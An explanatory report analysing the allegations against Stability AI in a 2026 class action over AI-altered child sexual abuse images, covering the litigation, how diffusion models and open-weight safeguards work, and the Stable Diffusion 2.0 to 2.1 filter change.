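# Allegations against Stability AI in the July 2026 class action over AI-made child sexual abuse images

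## The lawsuit, the defendants and open-weight image models

On July 7, 2026, the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, filed a new version of their complaint in a federal court in California. It added two plaintiffs to the original three and named a second defendant, Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models. All five plaintiffs allege that someone used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them as minors into child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Under US federal law, CSAM includes images altered so that an identifiable child appears in sexually explicit conduct, even if no camera recorded any abuse.

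Stability AI became part of a case about Grok because of an app. Police in Tennessee arrested an acquaintance of the first plaintiff in December 2025 and searched his phone. The plaintiffs now allege that the app he used relied on Stability AI's image tools, though in March they had named Grok. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the two law firms bringing the case, also alleges that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM and removed stronger restrictions after a safer version proved less popular. The firm alleges that this provided the technology for "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Stability AI rejects any suggestion that safety is not a top priority for it.

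### The case from March to July

Three teenagers from Tennessee, suing as Jane Does 1, 2 and 3, filed the case on March 16, 2026 in the San José division of the Northern District of California (No. 5:26-cv-02246). Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) is 44 pages long and names only xAI as a defendant. The plaintiffs say Jane Doe 1 learned of the images in early December 2025, when an anonymous Instagram user sent her some of them and then a link to a server with images of at least 18 other girls, many of whom she knew from school. She began alerting the others and their families, and a police investigation followed. Through that investigation, Jane Does 2 and 3 learned in February 2026 that the same person had used their pictures. The plaintiffs allege that he traded the files online for sexual images of other minors.

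He had not used the Grok chatbot or the social media platform X to make them. Huo (2026) reported in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that the plaintiffs, citing law enforcement, connected him to xAI through an unnamed app.

The July amendment added Jane Doe 4, a woman in her twenties in Wyoming, and Jane Doe 5, from Wisconsin. Jane Doe 4 alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph of her at about age 11. He died two days after police charged him, so he will not stand trial. Jane Doe 5 alleges that an adult relative of a classmate used Grok on a picture from her eighth-grade graduation, when she was 14. Police arrested and charged the relative, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* (2026).

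Both new plaintiffs blame Grok. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the plaintiffs added Stability AI in connection with the claims of the three Tennessee teenagers. The facts about Jane Doe 4, which dominated the July coverage, have no bearing on Stability AI.

The plaintiffs allege that xAI released an image and video generator knowing that it could produce CSAM, promoted its sexual features, and left out safeguards that its competitors used. They say xAI profited from subscribers and from outside apps that paid for access to the model. They also allege that xAI obstructed the investigation of Jane Doe 4's stepfather. They say its one report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports from internet companies, included the original photograph but no generated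 images or IP address. At least one of the March claims looks overstated. The lawyers wrote that xAI had used none of the industry's standard methods, but six paragraphs later acknowledged that Grok had a standing instruction against CSAM, which they expected to fail. xAI did not respond to requests for comment from CyberScoop or NPR.

The news coverage can be confusing for two reasons. First, SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Second, a separate proposed class action over Grok deepfakes (images altered or generated by AI to show a real person doing something they did not do) is under way in the same courthouse, with four other plaintiffs. The rulings that have made headlines came in that case, including the judge's refusal to pause the suit or move it to Texas, reported in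 Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

### What a complaint establishes

A complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit, does not establish any facts. In it, the plaintiffs set out what they believe happened and which laws they think the defendant broke, before anyone has cross-examined a witness or read the defendant's internal files. An amended complaint replaces the earlier one, and plaintiffs can use it to change their account of the facts as well as to add parties. Lawyers mark some statements "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs believe something is true but do not know it first-hand. The March allegation that the Tennessee app had a licence from xAI, or had bought access in some other way, was made on information and belief.

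In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The case is only a proposed class action until a judge certifies the class, which requires the lawyers to show, among other things, that the members' claims have enough in common for one court to decide them together. In March the lawyers proposed a single class of people whose childhood pictures Grok had altered into sexualized images, and put its size at thousands or more. The July version has two nationwide classes, one for each company, each with a Tennessee subclass. The class against Stability AI would cover anyone in the United States whose real images as a minor were used to produce sexually explicit content through an app built on the company's models. Membership therefore depends on which model an app used, which very few victims can know.

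None of the allegations against either company is proven.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stability AI develops models that generate text, images, video and audio. It released Stable Diffusion with research partners in 2022. *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, Stability AI's 2023 paper for Congress, describes Stable Diffusion as a "latent diffusion" model, which turns a written prompt into a new image.

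Training such a model takes a very large collection of captioned images. A program adds random static to an image, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the picture completely, and the model estimates that static. The program compares the estimate with the static it added, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next estimate slightly more accurate. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode a good deal about how the things in the captions tend to look. "Latent" means that the model works on a compressed version of each image, which reduces the computing enough for an ordinary home computer with a good graphics card to run the trained model.

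To generate an image, the model applies the same skill to pure static. It estimates which part of the static does not belong in a picture matching the prompt and removes some of it. It repeats this on the result, typically a few dozen times, until a clear image remains. A second component then expands that image to full size. Many models can also alter an existing photograph.

The user writes the prompt but controls none of the steps between it and the finished image. Lieff Cabraser stressed this in March because it supports the argument that the image is the model's own creation. Stability AI told Congress nearly the opposite, that AI is a tool like a paintbrush or Photoshop and the user ultimately determines what comes out. Both descriptions fit how the model works reasonably well, so responsibility will have to be decided on other grounds.

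What a model can depict depends on its training images. The company's example is a generated hand with nine fingers. The model had learned from its examples that a hand is a flesh-coloured thing with some number of appendages, but it had no stored hands in which to look up the right number. The March complaint describes a neural network "storing billions of files". The company's account is closer to the truth, because the weights are far too small to hold the training set. They can still retain too much of a particular image, a problem known as overfitting, which the company acknowledged in the same paper.

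A model can also combine things that never appeared together in its training data. One example in the paper for Congress is an astronaut on a pink horse. The plaintiffs' theory depends on this ability. They argue that a model that has learned from sexual images of adults and everyday images of children can produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. In March they went further and claimed that the only sure prevention is a model that cannot generate sexual images of anyone. That may be right about the model alone, but it is too strong for a whole service, which can also check finished images automatically and block prohibited ones before they reach the user. The same complaint recommends such checks.

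Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on a subset of LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to captioned images on the web. One question is whether that subset contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Another is whether it contained enough lawful sexual imagery for the model to be able to generate CSAM even without training on any. Removing every illegal image would address only the first question.

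### Hosted and open-weight models

Grok is a hosted model, meaning it runs on its maker's servers. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights, run them on their own computer and modify them.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The maker | Anyone with a copy of the weights |
| Who sees the requests | The maker | Whoever runs that copy |
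| Who can block a request or a user | The maker | Whoever runs that copy |
| What an update does | Changes the model for everyone | Adds a new version, while old copies keep working |
| Whether the maker can recall it | Yes, by switching it off | No, only stop offering it for download |

Other companies can sell access to a hosted model through their own apps, but each request still goes to the maker's servers. The lawyers relied heavily on this in the March complaint, arguing that xAI's machines must have produced, stored and sent out the image, whatever app a person had used.

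That inference fails for an open-weight model. A developer can download the weights, run them on rented servers and charge customers for the results, and the company that trained the model never receives the requests. Michigan Public reports that Stability AI generally cannot see what users ask its models for. Stability AI also runs its own hosted applications, over which it has the same kind of control that xAI has over Grok, but the accusation in this case concerns the models it gave away.

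Stability AI argues that giving its models away widens access, because developers can freely use, integrate and adapt them. It told Congress that, by some measures, interest in Stable Diffusion had grown faster than interest in any other open software project in recent history. The plaintiffs object that people who make nudify apps have the same freedom.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard, or "guardrail" in much of the press coverage, is any measure meant to stop a model from producing prohibited images. How well it works in an open-weight model depends on where the developer puts it.

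The earliest point at which a maker can act is in the training data, by filtering out certain images, such as sexual ones, before the model learns from them. The effect carries over to every downloaded copy. But a filter broad enough to satisfy the plaintiffs also removes lawful nudity, and the maker can't apply it afterwards to a model that people already have. Other people can also restore some of what the filter kept out by continuing the training on a smaller set of images, a practice known as fine-tuning.

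A developer can also adjust the trained model before release, using human judgements of its output to steer it away from some kinds of image. The released weights include this adjustment too. But with this method the model may still be able to produce those images, and anyone who can retrain it can weaken its learned tendency to avoid them.

A safety classifier is a separate program that checks each generated image and blocks it if it looks prohibited. Users of a hosted service have no access to the classifier, but someone running a downloaded copy can remove it because it is separate from the model's weights. CyberScoop reports that Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with such a classifier and that other developers could create modified versions that bypassed it.

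The hosting service has the widest choice of measures against misuse. Its operator can reject a request before the model runs, keep records, close accounts, report users to NCMEC and fix a weakness for all users at once. These measures are not included with the model's weights. A nudify app that runs its own copy of the model could adopt them all, but has no commercial reason to.

In the March complaint, when xAI was the only defendant, Lieff Cabraser listed eleven measures as industry standard. At least six depend on whoever runs the model being willing to apply them: filters on prompts, standing instructions to the model, checks on finished images, matching against known CSAM, reports to the authorities, and removal of images on request. The maker of an open-weight model can take only a few measures itself before release, chiefly filtering the data, steering the model and having outside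 experts try to break it. It can also attach a licence, as Stability AI does. That licence prohibits unlawful, exploitative or misleading use, so the company has grounds to object to a nudify app, but the licence gives it no way to detect one. Most of the argument over Stability AI is therefore about choices it made before releasing each version, especially the plaintiffs' allegation that it tightened the restrictions once and then loosened them.

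## What the complaints allege against Stability AI

Stability AI is a defendant because of a single app on a phone in Tennessee. The plaintiffs also make broad accusations about how the company trained and released its models, but these can help the three Tennessee teenagers only if the app ran on one of those models. In March, the teenagers' lawyers attributed the same images to xAI.

### The app on the phone

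The March complaint covers the app in four paragraphs. Lieff Cabraser's lawyers first wrote that police had told Jane Doe 2's mother the tool was xAI's and the acquaintance had accessed it through an app on his phone. She had never heard of the company, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Teens allege Musk’s Grok chatbot made sexual images of them as minors*. The lawyers then wrote, without qualification, that the app "relied on Grok's image- and video-producing tools". They added, on information and belief, that the app was a paying "cut-out or middleman" for xAI, and that xAI's servers must have generated the images because the company had never released the Grok model itself.

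The police conversation is the complaint's only source for the link to xAI, and the account of it is second-hand. The lawyers applied this account to all three girls without describing how police had matched the app to each girl's pictures.

Their evidence for licensing was even weaker. They cited xAI's announcement of a service that lets other companies build on Grok's image generator, and five customers named in it, but did not allege that the acquaintance's app was one of them. xAI announced the service on January 28, 2026, about a month after police arrested the acquaintance. The announcement is not evidence of an earlier arrangement, though one may have existed.

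The lawyers also put the earliest possible date for the images at July 28, 2025, because xAI released Grok's image and video generator then. But one file showing Jane Doe 1 was made from a family photograph taken in August 2024. If the app ran on Stable Diffusion, which had been available since 2022, someone could have altered that photograph almost a year before the lawyers' starting date.

In July the lawyers wrote that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", Michigan Public reported. The sentence closely follows the March one but names a different company and leaves out video. The omission may be loose drafting, since Stability AI also makes video models. But the acquaintance's files included at least one video, and the quoted wording doesn't explain what produced it.

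The July wording comes from the NPR report that Michigan Public carried, the law firm's release, and CyberScoop's article. Together they quote two full sentences about Stability AI and paraphrase the rest. None of them includes a reason for the change or directly states what happened to the claim that the app used Grok. The lawyers could have replaced that claim, kept it alongside the new one, or pleaded the two as alternatives, which federal procedure allows even when they contradict each other.

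There is some evidence that the claims against Stability AI replaced an earlier claim against xAI. In its March release, Lieff Cabraser alleged that xAI profited "through third-party app licensing". In May, the firm's case page, *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026), still included that claim and did not mention Stability AI. The July release omits the licensing claim and mentions third-party apps only in connection with Stability AI.

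The class definitions suggest that at least one of the three Tennessee teenagers still has a claim against xAI. The July complaint has a Tennessee subclass for each company, and a plaintiff has to belong to a class to represent it. Jane Does 4 and 5 are from other states, so they could not represent the Tennessee subclass against xAI. Michigan Public also reports that the lawyers updated the complaint "to add" the sentence about Stability AI.

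MLex's *Teens file amended US claims alleging Grok made sexual images of them* (2026), published on the day of the filing, also seems to support this reading but deserves little weight. The summary describes an amended complaint in which a single perpetrator used Grok to alter pictures of high school girls. It doesn't mention Stability AI or either of the new perpetrators, so it may just repeat the March version.

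The teenagers have probably kept some claim against xAI and added one against Stability AI, either jointly or in the alternative. Both claims could be true, since a developer can connect one app to several models.

After the amendment, the case against xAI no longer depends on the Tennessee app, because Jane Does 4 and 5 allege that people used Grok directly, but the case against Stability AI depends entirely on the app. If the app ran on another company's model, Jane Does 1, 2 and 3 have no claim against Stability AI, and the proposed class suing the company has no representative unless the lawyers find a new plaintiff.

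### From the training data to the app

The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models on data containing CSAM and released version 1.0 as an open-weight model, with a safety classifier that other developers could bypass. Version 2.0 had stronger safeguards, but users disliked it, and the company allegedly removed the safeguards from a later release to win them back. According to the plaintiffs, developers then built nudify apps on Stability AI's models, and the acquaintance in Tennessee used one of them.

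Accounts of the first allegation differ. In its July release, Lieff Cabraser describes the models in one passage as trained on CSAM, and in another as trained on a dataset "known to contain CSAM". These are different claims, because Stability AI used only part of LAION-5B, and illegal images listed in the dataset may never have reached the model. The quoted phrase also leaves open who knew, and when. CyberScoop reports the strongest version, that Stability AI already knew when it released version 1.0 that it had trained the model on CSAM. The article refers here to a 2023 Stanford study, which cannot by itself show what the company knew at the 2022 release, although it could bear on the company's decision to keep offering the model afterwards.

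CyberScoop also reports that the training data made it easier for developers to create versions that bypassed the classifier. But developers could have removed the classifier even if Stability AI had trained the model only on lawful images. The training data instead affected what the model could generate once the classifier was gone.

CyberScoop quotes a description of "disgruntled" users who found the new restrictions "prude" and "unpopular". Michigan Public supports this with news coverage from November 2022 and a later research paper on the models' popularity, but does not say whether the plaintiffs cite either. The accounts also differ on when Stability AI removed the safeguards. The firm says the company stripped them from its "next release", while Michigan Public refers to "more recent releases". Stability AI's release record could show whether the company relaxed the safeguards at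 all, and in which version.

None of the accounts gives a figure or a source for the claim that nudify apps spread because of these models. They also don't explain how the plaintiffs now know which model the Tennessee app used.

Reporters quoted two sentences in full, one about the app and one about what Stability AI knew, and neither is qualified with "information and belief". Reporters only paraphrased the other allegations, so it is unclear whether the lawyers qualified those. The lack of a qualifier is not a strong reason to believe an allegation here, because the March sentence that attributed the app to Grok was also unqualified.

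The weight of the allegations depends largely on which version of Stable Diffusion the app used, and none of the accounts identifies it. If the app used version 1, the later decision to loosen the safeguards did not harm these three plaintiffs, and their case rests mainly on the training data and the open release. If it used a model released after version 2, the loosened safeguards become central, and the CSAM allegation loses much of its force because the firm makes it only about early versions. Version 2 itself would be awkward for the plaintiffs because they present it as the safer version.

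The plaintiffs could reply that Version 2 shows the company could build a more restricted model, which would help their case whichever version the app used. Annika Martin, the Lieff Cabraser lawyer leading the case, made roughly this point to NPR, saying that the company "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in".

The accusations repeatedly refer to what Stability AI knew, but they differ on what that was. In the release, Martin says both companies knew that a model able to make explicit deepfakes of adults could make CSAM just as well. The plaintiffs could prove this claim about what a model can do without showing that anyone at Stability AI knew of illegal images in the training data. The lawyers also wrote, in a sentence quoted by CyberScoop, that the company "knew" its models "would foreseeably be used to generate CSAM" unless it built in suitable safeguards. This wording blurs the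 difference between what the company knew and what it could have foreseen, which matters because some of the legal claims require actual knowledge.

None of the three accounts includes an allegation that Stability AI knew about the app on the acquaintance's phone or dealt with its developer. In July the lawyers alleged only that the app relied on Stability AI's tools, and a developer can rely on an open-weight model without its maker knowing. In March they had alleged a commercial relationship between xAI and the app.

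The lawyers have been blunter about motive outside court. Vanessa Baehr-Jones, whose firm is bringing the case with Lieff Cabraser, said that Stability AI "deliberately chose growth over children's safety". Martin told NPR that the company, for profit, "rolled those guardrails right back" once it saw that "nobody wanted to use their model". "Nobody" exaggerates the claim in the firm's own release, which says only that the restricted version proved less popular.

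Growth does not necessarily mean profit for a company that gives its models away. The March complaint could cite the $30 or $40 monthly price of subscriptions that included Grok's image tools, but a free download of Stable Diffusion earns nothing directly. To prove a profit motive, the plaintiffs would need to show how wider use brought in money, perhaps through investment or paid services. They would need less evidence for Baehr-Jones's version, that the company wanted more people to adopt the model.

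### Who could recover, and what they want

The firm's summary limits the class against Stability AI to victims of apps built on the company's models, which could exclude many people. Someone whose abuser ran Stable Diffusion on a home computer may fall outside the class unless the full definition counts ordinary desktop software as an app. The summary also leaves open how much a developer can retrain a model before an app is no longer "built on" it. The class appears to cover every version of Stable Diffusion, so Stability AI could argue that victims of apps using version 1 and those using a much later model are complaining about different decisions, which would make their claims harder to decide together.

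The plaintiffs are suing under state law, the federal Trafficking Victims Protection Act and Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child exploitation crimes sue for damages. Michigan Public reports that the companies are accused of producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking ventures, negligence, defective product design and public nuisance. The March complaint had 13 counts, including two under California statutes on unfair competition and the commercial use of a person's likeness.

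Masha's Law allows a victim to claim either actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. The March complaint describes that sum as "per victim" in one paragraph and "per violation" in another, a large difference when one person appears in many images. At one award per victim, every thousand class members would add $150 million. The July accounts don't estimate the size of the class against Stability AI. The plaintiffs also seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others rather than compensate the victim.

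In March the three teenagers described severe anxiety, and two said they had trouble sleeping. Jane Doe 1 had needed special arrangements at school, and Jane Doe 2 feared that college admissions officers would find the images and think they were real. Police told all three that the files were now in a national database run by NCMEC. They can expect a notice whenever their files appear in a criminal case, possibly for the rest of their lives.

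The plaintiffs are asking for money and a court order that would make the companies install better safeguards. An order against xAI could change Grok for every user. An order against Stability AI could cover its future models, its hosted services and the downloads it still offers, but if the Tennessee app runs on a downloaded copy, the app could keep working as before.

### What discovery would have to produce

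A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a case before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge then assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, if they are specific enough to be plausible, and decides whether they would amount to breaking the law. When Stability AI asked for an earlier copyright case over Stable Diffusion to be dismissed, it disputed some of the facts in the complaint, but the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) explains that such disputes were irrelevant at that stage. The judge allowed the claim of direct copyright infringement to continue. A similar ruling in this case would not mean that the judge believed the Tennessee app used Stable Diffusion.

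The evidence would come in discovery, when each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other and from outsiders.

| Allegation | Evidence that would test it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| The app ran on a Stability AI model | The app's identity, its model file and its server records | The app's developer and, for the phone, the police |
| Stability AI knew that its training data contained CSAM | Checks of the data and internal messages from before the first release | Stability AI and its research partners |
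| It loosened the safeguards to win users | The filter settings for each version and the discussions behind them | Stability AI |
| It did so for profit | Business plans, revenue records and presentations to investors | Stability AI |
| Its models became the basis for nudify apps | Model files from a range of such apps | The apps' developers |

Stability AI has most of this, and the plaintiffs can demand it if the case reaches discovery. The evidence they need most is probably elsewhere. Police searched the phone, so they should know which app the acquaintance used, but they may not be able to tell from the phone which model the app used. If the app sent each photograph to a server and received a finished picture, the useful records are on that server. An expert could then compare the app developer's model file with the versions that Stability AI published, and would have a fair chance of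 recognising a modified copy.

The records would have to cover autumn 2025, when the acquaintance made at least some of the images. Proof that the app used Stable Diffusion a year earlier would not be enough, because a developer can switch models without telling users. One altered picture of Jane Doe 1 started as a photograph from September 20, 2025, and the lawyers trace an altered picture of Jane Doe 2 to a series from October 12. The acquaintance was arrested in late December.

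The developer may also be hard to reach. In March the lawyers wrote that the companies selling such apps are often abroad, where an American subpoena has much less force. Payment records could help identify the developer, but they would contain no information about the model.

"Image-producing tools" could also mean Stability AI's own hosted services. The firm's release points to the open-weight models, but if the developer had instead bought access to Stability AI's servers, the company might have records of the requests and could not say that it had no way to see them.

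Finally, the police could explain why they first named xAI. They may have found a technical record, or they may have relied on the app's description of itself or on something the acquaintance said. A developer has little reason to be accurate about which model an app uses, and the acquaintance may not have known. If the attribution to Stability AI comes from the same kind of source, it is no more reliable than the earlier one.

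## What the release record shows about relaxed safeguards

Stability AI relaxed a safeguard and announced the change at the time. On November 24, 2022, the company released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained with a strict filter against sexual images. Thirteen days later it released version 2.1, which used a much looser filter for the last stage of training. The plaintiffs allege that the company gave up safety to gain users. Stability AI said at the time that it loosened the filter because the strict version had also removed many harmless pictures of people. The records from those two weeks support parts of both accounts.

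| Version | Released | Published by | Filter for sexual images in the training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2022 | Stability AI and research partners | Nothing comparable to version 2.0's | CreativeML Open RAIL-M |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | Runway | Nothing comparable to version 2.0's | CreativeML Open RAIL-M |
| 2.0 | November 24, 2022 | Stability AI | Strict (threshold 0.1) | CreativeML Open RAIL++-M |
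| 2.1 | December 7, 2022 | Stability AI | Strict at first, then loose (0.98) | CreativeML Open RAIL++-M |
| XL 1.0 | July 2023 | Stability AI | The company says it filters, but gives no threshold | CreativeML Open RAIL++-M |
| 3 and 3.5 | 2024 | Stability AI | The company says it filters, but gives no threshold | Stability AI's own community licence |

### Version 1 and Runway's part in 1.5

Five researchers outside Stability AI developed the method behind Stable Diffusion, which they described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach et al., 2022). Four worked at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, and the fifth, Patrick Esser, worked at Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video and images. The Verge (2022) described Stability AI as the company that "funds and disseminates the software".

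The developers trained version 1 in stages. They made version 1.2 by training the weights of 1.1 for another 515,000 steps, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-2 Model Card* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of images.) For this stage, they chose images from LAION's lists that a program had judged attractive. Selecting images this way does not filter out sexual ones, so the main technical safeguard in version 1 was the safety classifier that came with the download, which users could remove.

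The licence was the other safeguard. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1* notes that the developers based it on one written for BLOOM, an open language model. Licences of this type let people use and modify a model freely, except for a list of forbidden uses. The licence's ban on unlawful use covers making CSAM.

The developers also published a list of misuses, but it was poorly suited to this problem. They acknowledge in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* that they copied the list from the documentation of an unrelated image generator and reused it for version 2.0. It includes impersonating people without their consent and making demeaning images of them. The list doesn't mention children, and its only entry about sexual content concerns the consent "of the people who might see it", which protects viewers rather than the person in the picture.

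Runway, not Stability AI, published version 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI has since been careful about which models it takes responsibility for. Ben Brooks, then its head of public policy, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that the company had taken over "exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion the year before. His written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Brooks, 2023), claimed filtered training data only for versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI". The company's current safety page, *Stable Safety*, uses the same qualification, which excludes all of version 1, including 1.5.

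If the app in Tennessee ran on version 1.5, Stability AI can argue in court that another company released the model. The plaintiffs would then have to rely on Stability AI's part in the earlier work, for which there is some evidence. Version 1.5 continued a line of models that Stability AI had funded and distributed. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Version 2* (2022), the page that accompanies the code, describes the original model as a collaboration with Runway and the Munich research group CompVis. Stability AI also credits two developers for version 2.0, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who both worked on the original research. Still, funding and distributing a project's earlier models is a weaker basis for blame than publishing the model in question. The proposed class covers victims of apps built on "Stability AI's models", and the two sides could easily disagree about whether that includes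 1.5.

### The strict filter in version 2.0

For version 2.0, Stability AI started from untrained weights instead of continuing from version 1, so any image filtered out of the training data would never influence the model. The company again used images from LAION-5B, but this time it filtered them with a program LAION had built to detect content that is "not safe for work" (NSFW), chiefly pornography. Unlike the safety classifier, which checks finished images, this program gives each training image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Stability AI set the threshold at 0.1, which it called "conservative", so an image had to look almost certainly harmless to get through.

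Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained the filter to users on Discord. He said Stability AI had to prevent people from generating either children or pornography, because a model that allowed both was a recipe for disaster (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, Fortune). According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Mostaque also said that no critic could give a comprehensible reason for releasing a model trained on both.

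This is very close to the plaintiffs' theory that a model able to produce images of children and sexual images of adults can combine the two. It is probably the best public evidence for their claim that the company understood the danger. But it dates from November 2022, so it does not establish what anyone at Stability AI understood that August, when version 1 came out. It also has nothing to do with whether the company knew of illegal images in its training data.

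Mostaque also told the critics that they could fine-tune version 2.0 on sexual images themselves, so he did not expect the filter to stop a determined user. Stability AI could use this to argue that a stricter model would not have stopped the people who build nudify apps. The plaintiffs could answer that extra work still deters some people, and that the company would not have supplied the capability ready-made.

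Version 2.0 was not stricter in every respect. A user who wanted to run the safety classifier wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the forum of the AI teaching group fast.ai, that it seemed to be off by default and that they could find no instructions for turning it back on. The file history of the official download, Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2*, has an entry titled "disable safety checker", which gives no reason. Another forum user had assumed that the new model was inherently safe because of its training data, and the developers may have thought the same. They did warn, on the page accompanying the code, against using the weights in a product "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations", which left anyone building a product to add those safeguards.

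The plaintiffs describe 2.0 as the version with stronger safeguards, which is right about the training data but looks wrong about the classifier.

### What users complained about

On the day of the release, The Verge reported that users were angry about an update that "nerfs" the model's ability to produce sexual images and to imitate particular artists. Meyer reported accusations of censorship. Creative Bloq quoted one user who thought "the end user" should decide about sexual content, and another who complained that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". The Decoder quoted the moderator of a Discord group, who argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything.

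Users could also no longer request pictures in the style of a named artist, and they found it harder to generate celebrities. Mostaque told The Verge that the company had not filtered out the artists, and that those changes came from the way the software encoded and retrieved data. Version 2.0 had a new text encoder, which turns a written prompt into numbers the model can use, so prompts that had worked well in version 1 often gave different results. Another user quoted by Creative Bloq doubted that the model could match the quality of its predecessors after losing so many good images, since "it can’t create something it has never seen before".

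The plaintiffs allege that the safer version was unpopular because it was safer, and some users said the same. But Stability AI changed both the filter and the text encoder in that release, so users who went back to version 1 may have wanted the sexual images, the artists' styles, or better pictures of people. Download figures alone can't show which of these reasons led users to switch back.

### What changed in version 2.1

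Stability AI wrote on December 7, in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), that it had "listened to our users and adjusted the filters". According to the post, the 2.0 data had greatly improved pictures of architecture, interiors, landscapes and wildlife, but the 2.0 filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company said the new filter still removed adult content but was "less aggressive" and produced fewer false positives, meaning harmless images wrongly marked as sexual. It promised better anatomy and hands, and said that many old prompts worked again.

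Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, published the same day by a company that makes software for AI developers, supports the point about people. It called the 2.0 filter "overly aggressive" and attributed worse pictures of people, sexual or not, to the shortage of people in the training data. It also mentioned the larger share of other subjects in the data, so the filter may not explain the whole decline. The account is not very independent, since it appeared alongside Stability AI's own explanation and may partly repeat it. Stability AI's documentation for 2.0 had also listed faces and people as a weakness of the model, but the company adapted that document from version 1's, so the warning may be older than the filter.

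The post gave no numbers, but Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the page where Microsoft offers the model to its cloud customers, lists them. The developers trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the threshold still at 0.1, then raised it to 0.98 for a final 155,000 steps. They also made a 2.1 model of the same size for lower-resolution images and trained it for 220,000 extra steps, all at 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*.

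Moving a threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 covers nearly the whole scale. An invented example shows what that can do. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of people, 900 of them harmless and 100 sexual, and the detection program scores them like this:

| Score | Harmless pictures | Sexual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 600 | 1 |
| From 0.1 to 0.98 | 290 | 29 |
| Above 0.98 | 10 | 70 |

With the threshold at 0.1, the model is trained on 601 pictures, only one of them sexual, but 300 harmless pictures are lost, a third of the harmless ones. At 0.98 it is trained on 920 pictures, of which 30 are sexual. About nine in ten of the 319 added pictures are harmless. Stability AI could therefore truthfully say that the looser setting mostly restored ordinary pictures of people, and the plaintiffs could also truthfully say that it increased the number of sexual pictures thirtyfold.

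The real proportions could be quite different. Programs of this kind often give very high scores to obvious cases, so a threshold of 0.98 may still catch most pornography, but it may also miss a lot. Stability AI's training records should show how many images the new setting admitted, and a sample of those images would show how many were sexual. That count would cover sexual images in general. The program did not test for CSAM, so neither threshold establishes whether any illegal image got through.

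The looser stage made up roughly 8% of version 2.1's total training steps, but that small share doesn't mean the change was trivial. Version 2.0 took about 1.69 million steps, and 2.1 added 155,000. Microsoft lists a batch size of 2,048 images, which would mean that the model processed some 317 million images in the looser stage, counting repeats. Later training also tends to affect a model's output more than earlier training does.

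Further down its page, Microsoft also gives 0.1 as the filter setting for the training data, without mentioning the change. The sentence matches the one in the 2.0 documentation, so someone probably forgot to update it. An attempt at concealment is unlikely, because 0.98 appears in the page's first paragraph and Stability AI itself advertised "a less restrictive NSFW filtering" on the day of the release.

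### Safety traded for adoption?

According to the plaintiffs, Stability AI had a safer model, saw that people didn't want it and gave them a less safe one. The dates fit this reading, as does the company's statement that it had listened to its users. The size of the change also supports it, because a company that wanted only to recover harmless pictures could have tried an intermediate threshold or paid people to check the doubtful images. Stability AI may have tried other settings and found them inadequate, but it did not say so in the announcement.

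Two weeks before Stability AI announced that it had loosened the filter, its founder, Mostaque, had defended the filter as a way to prevent sexual images of children. In the announcement, the company wrote about anatomy, hands and pop culture but did not mention children. By Mostaque's reasoning, a model trained on more sexual images should have been trained on fewer images of children, but the company announced no such step. It would presumably reply that version 2.1 still excluded adult content, so the danger he described had not returned. Whether that is true depends on what the filter's 0.98 setting let through.

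Brooks's testimony could also help the plaintiffs. He told the Senate that removing unsafe images before they reach the model "can help to prevent users from generating harmful images", which makes it hard for Stability AI to argue that filtering training data is useless. He did not tell the senators that the company had loosened its filter seven months earlier.

Lieff Cabraser's allegation that Stability AI chose to "strip" the restrictions is too strong for version 2.1. The company kept a filter, although a much weaker one, and kept the same licence and list of misuses. It also had a plausible technical reason for weakening the filter, since a model that draws people badly is a worse product for advertising agencies and children's illustrators as well as for people who want pornography.

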